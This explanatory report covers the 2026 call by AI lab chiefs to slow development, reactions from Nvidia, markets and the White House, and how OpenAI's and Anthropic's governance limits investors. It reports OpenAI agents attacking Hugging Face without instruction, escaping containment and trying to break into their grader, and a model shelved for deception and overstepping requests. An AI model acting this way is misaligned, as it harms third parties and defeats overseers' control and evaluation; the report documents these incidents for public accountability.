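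## The lab chiefs' call of September 2026 to slow AI development

On Saturday 12 September 2026, less than seven months after refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's chief executive argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). A slowdown could affect almost everyone with money in AI. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, argued against a slowdown the following week, and President Trump sided with him.

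### The employees' statement

Two months earlier, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, had warned that automating AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask for a slowdown itself.

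Many of the signatories were senior. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

The argument became much more public in the week before Amodei's essay. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, said he was resigning because both companies were gambling with people's lives, according to the Chinese news report *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (凤凰网, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

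### What Amodei proposed

Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to, and had also tried to break into the program that graded their work. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

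He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when Jaan Tallinn and others called for a six-month pause. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so he thought researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such faults, and he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He was not asking labs to stop training models, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

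His plan had three steps. Each lab would give a team of independent evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. The team would check whether the lab kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever other labs did.

Labs in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law. As a last step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, though he acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify.

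The evaluators matter to the other two steps because a lab will not keep to a limit for long if it suspects its rivals are cheating.

### What the other lab chiefs endorsed

The other three agreed with the general idea more than with the plan. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). He had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Days before, he had dismissed an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction as a "psy op", according to the Chinese business commentary *阿莫迪的响指* (锦缎, 2026).

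Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Hassabis wrote that the essay's direction was correct but that "the details need working through".

Only Amodei attached a specific safety measure to his statement. Altman's decision about the share sale was also concrete, and it meant OpenAI's investors would have to wait longer for an easy way to sell. But it did not limit how fast OpenAI developed its models.

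### How Nvidia and the markets responded

Huang stated Nvidia's opposition on 15 September at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, where he and Amodei spoke one after the other. "Run as fast as you can," Huang said, according to a Guardian report relayed in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* (정, 2026) reports that he called safety an engineering problem, which companies could manage by testing their products properly and holding back any they could not show to be safe. He thought the market already controlled the risks and that no new laws were needed.

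This rule is reasonable for finished products, but it does not cover the incident that worried Amodei most. OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment while working on tasks OpenAI had set them, so a decision about whether to release the model would have come too late to prevent the escape.

Huang had sounded more flexible in August, when he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he was telling CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). A few days later he called fears of extinction a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

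Huang's August remark and his later opposition may be consistent. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals keep buying chips and Nvidia loses little. A limit on the whole industry could reduce demand from all of Nvidia's largest customers at once. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to prefer voluntary restraint, though Huang may simply have believed what he said.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted new rules, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly rejected. Huang also questioned Amodei about his warnings at a White House meeting on 29 September, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia still agreed to buy more Anthropic shares in November.

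Google, another large shareholder in Anthropic, had an executive on Amodei's side, since Hassabis is also chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet.

Share prices fell on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay. The figures below for SoftBank, the other Asian and European companies, and the cloud companies come from 凤凰网. The rest come from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

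| Company | Connection with AI labs | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Large shareholder in OpenAI | Down 10% |
| SK Hynix | Makes memory chips | Down more than 6% |
| Micron | Makes memory chips | Down about 5% |
| Samsung Electronics | Makes memory chips | Down 4% |
| AMD | Designs AI chips | Down 4% |
| ASML | Makes machines for chip factories | Down more than 4% in morning trading |
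| Nvidia | Designs AI chips, owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic | Down 3.3% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet | Supply computing power, own shares in labs | Down slightly before the US market opened |

The wider market fell only slightly. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq lost 0.5%, while CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* reported that the Nasdaq itself fell 1%.

Chip companies' shares fell further than cloud companies' shares, which is consistent with investors fearing that labs would buy less hardware. SoftBank's fall is harder to interpret because its shareholders learned over the same weekend that the labs might slow down and that OpenAI would not go public that year, and either could have made them sell. The prices reflect only what traders expected and are not evidence that SoftBank, Microsoft or Amazon opposed the call.

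### Trump's refusal and the China argument

Trump had already come out against AI regulation by then. 정 reports that Trump and Huang agreed in opposing it during an unplanned public phone call on 14 September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference.

Two weeks later, Trump offered the labs a voluntary agreement instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

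The accord adopted part of Amodei's first step but left out any limit on the speed of development. This is probably why Nvidia could sign it, since a lab can admit evaluators and still buy as many chips as before.

The main argument against going further was that China would catch up. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley made it on the day the essay appeared. Amodei had accepted much of it in the essay, writing that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies hold. If that lead were twelve months, for example, American labs could delay by about twelve months in total before a Chinese lab overtook them.

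Amodei wanted to protect the lead by keeping the best chips out of China. In his follow-up essay of 30 November, he supported three export-control measures, including the AI Overwatch Act (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Nvidia had been lobbying against such limits since at least 2025. Amodei's plan therefore threatened Nvidia's business in two ways, by slowing its American customers and by keeping it out of the Chinese market.

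Some people who want a slowdown think this plan is too weak. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies where AI is heading, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing to it.

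Whether the United States can slow down without a deal depends mainly on how long safety research takes. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, the country can slow down for that long without falling behind China. If it takes much longer, then Sacks is right that slowing down alone would let China pass, and Lifland is right that a deal is necessary. In September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

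### Hassabis and Alphabet's lobbying

Anthropic can give its own money to a group such as Public First Action. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so Hassabis can endorse a policy but Alphabet decides what to lobby for.

Before September, Google opposed SB 1047 and asked for one national framework, which suggests that it wanted uniform rules more than strict ones.

None of this directly contradicts Hassabis. A national framework could include limits on the pace of development, and a company might reasonably want such limits to come from Congress instead of fifty states. Google also signed the White House accord. But all the lobbying came before he endorsed the essay, so it can't show whether Alphabet has adopted his view. Alphabet's position on a bill that limits how fast labs may advance would be better evidence.

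### What had changed by December

Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, was working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees got desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to remove some sensitive findings from what the METR employees publish.

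The other labs that signed the accord had also promised to use outside evaluators. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had already investigated the Hugging Face attack, but investigating one incident is different from having evaluators inside a lab all the time.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the writer SE Gyges doubted that METR could restrain Anthropic at all, because it had too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with lab employees. Gyges thought that an accountant with such ties would have to turn down the audit. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors also fails on one point, because a bank cannot tell its supervisors to leave.

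METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the part of Anthropic's August report about AI automating AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could tell readers if it did. This is useful evidence of METR's independence, though the review gave METR no power to make Anthropic act on its findings.

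It is harder to say whether any lab slowed down. One OpenAI model fell short in alignment tests, and the company shelved it in September. But on the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched a large set of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. On 30 November Amodei wrote that "now everything is happening faster". He had predicted that a paced industry would still look fast from outside, so the public can't easily tell whether the industry is pacing itself. Evaluators inside the labs would be much better placed to judge.

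In October, after the call, the super PAC Leading the Future was still campaigning against candidates who supported stricter rules. Its largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, but the campaigning is weak evidence of what they thought of Amodei's essay, because the network had opposed such rules since long before it was published.

### Was the call costless?

Sacks made the sceptics' case by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. A company that promises to slow down only if everyone else does gives up nothing until everyone else agrees. Amodei's essay lends the sceptics some support, because he wrote that coordination would let labs do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

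Other critics saw a benefit for Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. 锦缎 argued that Anthropic's revenue growth was slowing and that the essay made this weakness look like prudence. It also thought that having evaluators inside the company would help it win customers in banking and medicine. At Dreamforce, Amodei said that people were using only 5% to 10% of the value current AI could offer, so the market could keep growing while development slowed. If he is right, a slowdown might cost Anthropic fairly little.

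The critics are right that the leader gains most when everyone slows down, but that doesn't explain why Musk and Altman agreed, since a slowdown would make it harder for them to catch up. They may have wanted to spend less on the race or to avoid harsher laws.

The best reply comes from Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. His *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes the labs as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Each might accept a slower pace if the others did too, but a lab that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the world gets the dangerous models anyway. Sincere and insincere labs in this position would both offer to slow down only if the others did, so attaching that condition is not evidence of bad faith.

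The steps a lab takes without waiting for others are better evidence. Anthropic admitted evaluators unconditionally, and METR used its access to publish an unflattering finding about the company. The call may also have lost the labs some business. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that it had alarmed some startups that build on the labs' models. But these are small sacrifices compared with holding back a leading model for months.

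Anthropic's investors do not seem to have suffered much either. Basu reports that the company's prospectus, which leaked in late September, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning disclosed a danger but did not promise to slow development because of it. Buyers still valued Anthropic at roughly $1 trillion in November, far above $380 billion in February. They might have paid more if Amodei had not written the essay, but he did not have to give up the share sale to call for a slowdown.

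His follow-up essay went somewhat further. He proposed a legal "speed limit" to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following his proposed rules voluntarily, and that he hoped to formalise those steps "over time". He also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it concluded that nobody could do so safely. Anthropic itself would make that judgement, and stopping would cost its shareholders far more than anything the company had done by December.

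## How OpenAI's nonprofit control has held against investors

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting the company's investors. The directors had full legal power to do so, but five days later they took him back and most of them agreed to leave. OpenAI has since restructured, partly because an investor made funding conditional on the change. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made OpenAI keep a nonprofit in control and give that nonprofit special powers over safety.

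### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its directors came to think donations would never pay for their plans, and in 2019 they moved its work into a new for-profit company so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a Harvard law paper by Fried and Reiter (2026), describes how little control the investors received. The nonprofit's directors ran the company, chose their own successors and owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, which was to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits everyone. AGI roughly means AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Most directors could hold no financial stake, and the company advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

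OpenAI also capped investors' returns. It said in 2019 that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. The caps determined who would get the money if AGI produced an enormous fortune, but they did little to make investors more patient before then, because an investor far below the cap gains from each extra dollar of profit just as an ordinary shareholder does.

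By 2023 Microsoft held 49% of the company and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no vote on who sat on the board.

### November 2023, day by day

On Friday 17 November the board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. At noon Sutskever and the outside directors told Altman by video call that they were dismissing him. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Microsoft heard only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned in protest.

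Microsoft promised publicly to keep working with OpenAI but privately pressed for Altman's return. By Saturday other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, were also pressing for it. Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its valuation when Thrive first invested. The purchase was unlikely to go ahead if OpenAI collapsed.

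OpenAI's senior managers also wanted Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, along with colleagues from OpenAI, to lead a new AI research team.

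On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman and now said he regretted it.

On Wednesday 22 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo would leave the board. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

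The directors' stated complaint was about honesty, and former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). Fried and Reiter think safety fears also played a part. They cite reports that Altman was rushing products out and had clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. On either account, Altman and the investors were on the same side, and the nonprofit's directors opposed them.

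### Why legal control was not enough

| Pressure on the board | Legal force | Practical force |
|---|---|---|
| Demands from Microsoft, Thrive and others | None, since investors could not remove directors | OpenAI needed their money and Microsoft's computing |
| Microsoft's job offer | None over the board | Staff could leave together and keep working |
| The planned share sale | None, but the buyers could presumably withdraw | Staff stood to lose a large payout |
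| The employees' letter | None, though employees were free to resign | The board would have controlled a company with almost no staff |

Only the directors could reinstate Altman, and they did so because the alternative was worse for them. Some investors considered suing, but the directors appear to have had no legal duty to make a profit, so a claim that they had failed to protect investors' money would have been weak.

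Microsoft did have one useful legal right, to OpenAI's intellectual property. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, notes that this right covered everything short of AGI. Employees who moved to Microsoft could therefore have continued much of the same work outside the nonprofit's control. If the directors wanted to make that work safer, refusing to give in could have defeated their purpose.

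Much of the investors' influence on the board came through OpenAI's employees. The board resisted the investors from Friday to Sunday and gave in two days after the employees' letter, which suggests that the staff mattered most. But the employees could threaten to leave together because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and the share sale gave them a financial reason to want Altman back.

### The restructuring of 2025

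In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The nonprofit would keep a large block of shares and run charitable programmes in health care, education and science.

Fried and Reiter attribute the plan at least partly to SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on replacing the capped company with an uncapped one. SoftBank was using money it had not yet paid to influence how the lab was organised. But the condition they describe concerned the cap and did not require OpenAI to remove the nonprofit from control, so the proposal went further on that point than SoftBank is known to have asked.

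The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year and used an outside financial adviser. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) defended the rest of the restructuring and said it would remain "fully compliant with its legal obligations".

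OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, giving SoftBank a company without a profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held 27% and other investors and staff held 47%. New share sales have since diluted these stakes. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's shares at close to $200 billion, or about 23% of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation of that year's funding round.

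The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, and does not depend on this percentage. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote of their own shares, and no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Based on the October 2025 stakes, Microsoft held more than a third of those votes and could have blocked any such removal.

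Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power to remove directors they think care too much about the mission. Fried and Reiter expect the power to have little effect, because the Foundation would choose the replacements. They are probably right that a single vote would change little, but the prospect of losing a seat might still make a director more cautious.

The Foundation also has a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow. It will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this rewards speed and could bias the people who decide whether a model is safe to release.

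### What the safety committee can decide

OpenAI made some 20 undertakings to the two attorneys general. The most important ones concern the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a small group of its directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee may:

- oversee and review safety and security in how OpenAI develops and releases models;
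- approve or refuse the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the company and the Foundation;
- require measures to reduce a risk;
- halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

A separate rule requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The rule also covers every decision the safety committee makes.

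On all other matters, the ordinary balancing rule for public benefit corporations applies, so the directors may consider shareholders' returns. These matters would normally include prices, acquisitions and new share sales. They also seem to include lobbying, and Not For Private Gain criticizes that inclusion. OpenAI's directors could therefore have lawfully considered investors' returns when the company backed SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have limited lawsuits over AI disasters. They would have had to ignore those returns only if they treated the bill as a safety issue in its own right.

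Outsiders can't tell exactly where that line is, because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or the 2024 board resolution that defines its powers.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. When the restructuring took effect, every other Foundation director also sat on the company's board. They therefore had to protect the mission as Foundation directors and, on most questions, balance it against profit as company directors. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only the Foundation.

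### One decision, step by step

Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that fails an internal test for deception. A rival has just released a better one, and OpenAI's investors want the company to start selling its new model.

The test results go first to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff. OpenAI (2025) said before that year's AI summit in Paris that the group assesses the risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. If the leaders decide to hold the model back, that decision can stand without a vote by the Foundation.

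OpenAI's safety committee can delay a model's release or demand more work on the model. If the question reaches the company's board, the directors are not allowed to count lost sales as a reason to go ahead.

The investors would have few legal ways to respond. They can't elect a new board. While OpenAI remains unlisted, only shareholders with at least 2% of the company, a stake worth about $17 billion at an $852 billion valuation, can sue its directors for failing to balance interests properly. OpenAI's charter also protects directors who followed the mission-only rule.

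Investors would keep the practical power they had in 2023. They could refuse to invest more, and employees who own shares could leave for a lab that releases more. A long delay would also make it harder for OpenAI to pay for the cloud services it has promised to buy. In the restructuring, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025).

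The mission-only rule also has a weakness that better drafting can't fully remove. A director who wanted the revenue could still argue from the mission, saying that sales pay for safety research or that a less careful lab would take the lead if OpenAI waited. Either argument might be sincere. The attorneys general could go to court if the committee approved the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, but they would first have to find out why it had agreed. Not For Private Gain calls for the committee to record its reasons when it makes each decision, which would help.

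### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced part of this problem in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

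Jain spoke for the company, but it isn't publicly known whether Jain, Altman, other executives or the safety committee made the decision. No investor is known to have objected. The case shows that OpenAI will hold back a finished model that fails its tests, but not that the Foundation's control was the reason, since an ordinary company might also refuse to sell a product that deceives its customers.

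Shelving the model also did fairly little harm to OpenAI's business, because customers already had something new to use. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before.

There is better evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or for how long, but the delays came months before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

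The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer exposed a different limit, because it happened during internal testing, before there was a release to stop. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but decided they did not need to stop them. The company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July after agents had crashed a server. The coalition Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the safety committee. The committee formally oversees development as well as release, but its few part-time directors can act only on information that reaches them, and the coalition found no public sign that they had their own staff.

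After the attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI did this while preparing to sell shares to the public. The pause suggests that investors' hopes for a share sale did not entirely override safety, though the company again did not say whether the committee had required it.

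### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for directors, like those of OpenAI's nonprofit, who choose their own successors and can sacrifice investors' profits for a public purpose. They identify only three companies that combine such guardians with investors whose interests clearly conflict with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

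When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would protect the brand's social mission. For two decades they settled disagreements with Unilever in private. In 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold investments in Unilever in response, and Gioino reports that the company's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli firm everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. The directors had hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

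The paper describes the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who removed Altman put the investors' whole stake at risk. Altman then came back, and most of those directors left. Sutskever and Murati, whom the paper counts among OpenAI's more safety-minded researchers, eventually started competing companies.

The comparison is persuasive about how such a decision can backfire, but less persuasive about how much damage it does. OpenAI's investors did extremely well after a frightening weekend, as its valuation rose from a reported $86 billion to $852 billion. Sutskever and Murati, who both signed the letter asking for Altman's return, might have left anyway. Unilever's fall in value also had other causes, including its failed bid for GSK's consumer health business in early 2022. Two cases are too few to show how often guardians do harm. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in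 an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

The paper's more useful point is that guardians can fail by doing too much as well as too little. Most critics worry that they will do too little. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim was too strong even then, given what the board had tried in 2023, and Kolter's testimony has since weakened it further.

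Fried and Reiter also expect that, in the near future, OpenAI's directors are more likely to do too little than too much. The new directors know what happened to the old ones, and engineers could take an abandoned project to another lab. The threat of staff leaving, which defeated the board in 2023, therefore still limits what the Foundation can do, whatever its legal powers.

### OpenAI's defence

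OpenAI can answer that the Foundation has real powers, that the safety committee has used them, and that the Foundation is adding people willing to disagree with the company. The Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee, and he can observe the company's board but not vote there. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has spent much of his career on the risk of catastrophe from AI. The Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate".

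Christiano's appointment answers one of the critics' complaints. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that Kolter was still the only director who served just the Foundation, and that two new directors who sat on both boards ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The appointment appears to fulfil the promise of a second separate director. Christiano also knows enough about AI to question what the company's researchers tell the committee.

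It is unclear whether the committee has enough help. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, testified in the spring that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may only have meant that the nonprofit does no research of its own. But the description is odd, because the nonprofit's committee can stop any release.

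### A share sale and the undertakings

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued over its turn towards profit, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken its founding agreement. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, and the structure approved in 2025 stayed in place.

Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) names Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as its banks. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had not decided when to list. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year. Not For Private Gain cites reports of a plan for 2027 or sooner.

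Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement, should its structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price. New shareholders might well pay less for a company whose directors must sometimes ignore shareholders' interests. No one has reported such a request, and OpenAI's decision to wait suggests it is in no hurry.

OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the written consent of both sides. It must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or of the company's mission. The notice requirement does not give the attorney general a veto, so one who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. A future attorney general might also care less than those who negotiated the agreement.

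The agreement also allows the Foundation to give up its Class N shares, and with them its power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation's board would make that decision, and most of its members also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control.

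## How Anthropic's trust and share classes limit investors

Anthropic limits its investors through its share structure rather than through a nonprofit parent like OpenAI's. It has five classes of shares, designed so that most of the people entitled to its profits have little say over who runs it. The seven founders control the ordinary shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the directors. The people who bought shares when Anthropic went public in November 2026 cannot outvote either group.

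### The five classes of shares

Anthropic described the share classes in its 26 October filing and left them essentially unchanged in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and founders, among others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
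| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| T | The trust (a single share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (a single share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Founders often keep extra votes when they take a company public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's trust is much more unusual, because it chooses most of the board without owning any economic share of the company. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, but the share structure is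 designed so that this would not reduce the founders' 50.1% voting share.

Two people cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* said the founders' share was meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve it. The shareholders presumably agreed, since the structure took effect.

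New buyers also accepted the lack of real voting power. Anthropic had expected to charge between $70 and $78 a share but sold them at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The $81.3 billion it raised from the public was a record, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* notes. Buyers might have paid still more for shares with real voting power.

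### What the strategic partners gave up and kept

Seven companies privately bought another $26 billion of shares at the same time: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. All of these shares are Class N, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Most of the buyers already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

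A Class N share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unconnected buyer. Amazon could therefore sell its stake to an investment fund that wanted to change Anthropic's policies, and the fund would get votes that Amazon never had. The founders would still keep their majority, because all Class A shares together carry a fixed 49.9% of the votes, and each new one only reduces the weight of the others.

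The partners still have contractual rights that determine when Anthropic can draw on promised funding, which chip deliveries unlock it, and what happens if Anthropic does not pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

The share sale reduced this kind of leverage somewhat. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain conditions, and it paid $10 billion of that for its new shares. AMD had promised up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and it paid $2.5 billion of that upfront. Anthropic therefore no longer has to meet conditions to get $12.5 billion of its funding.

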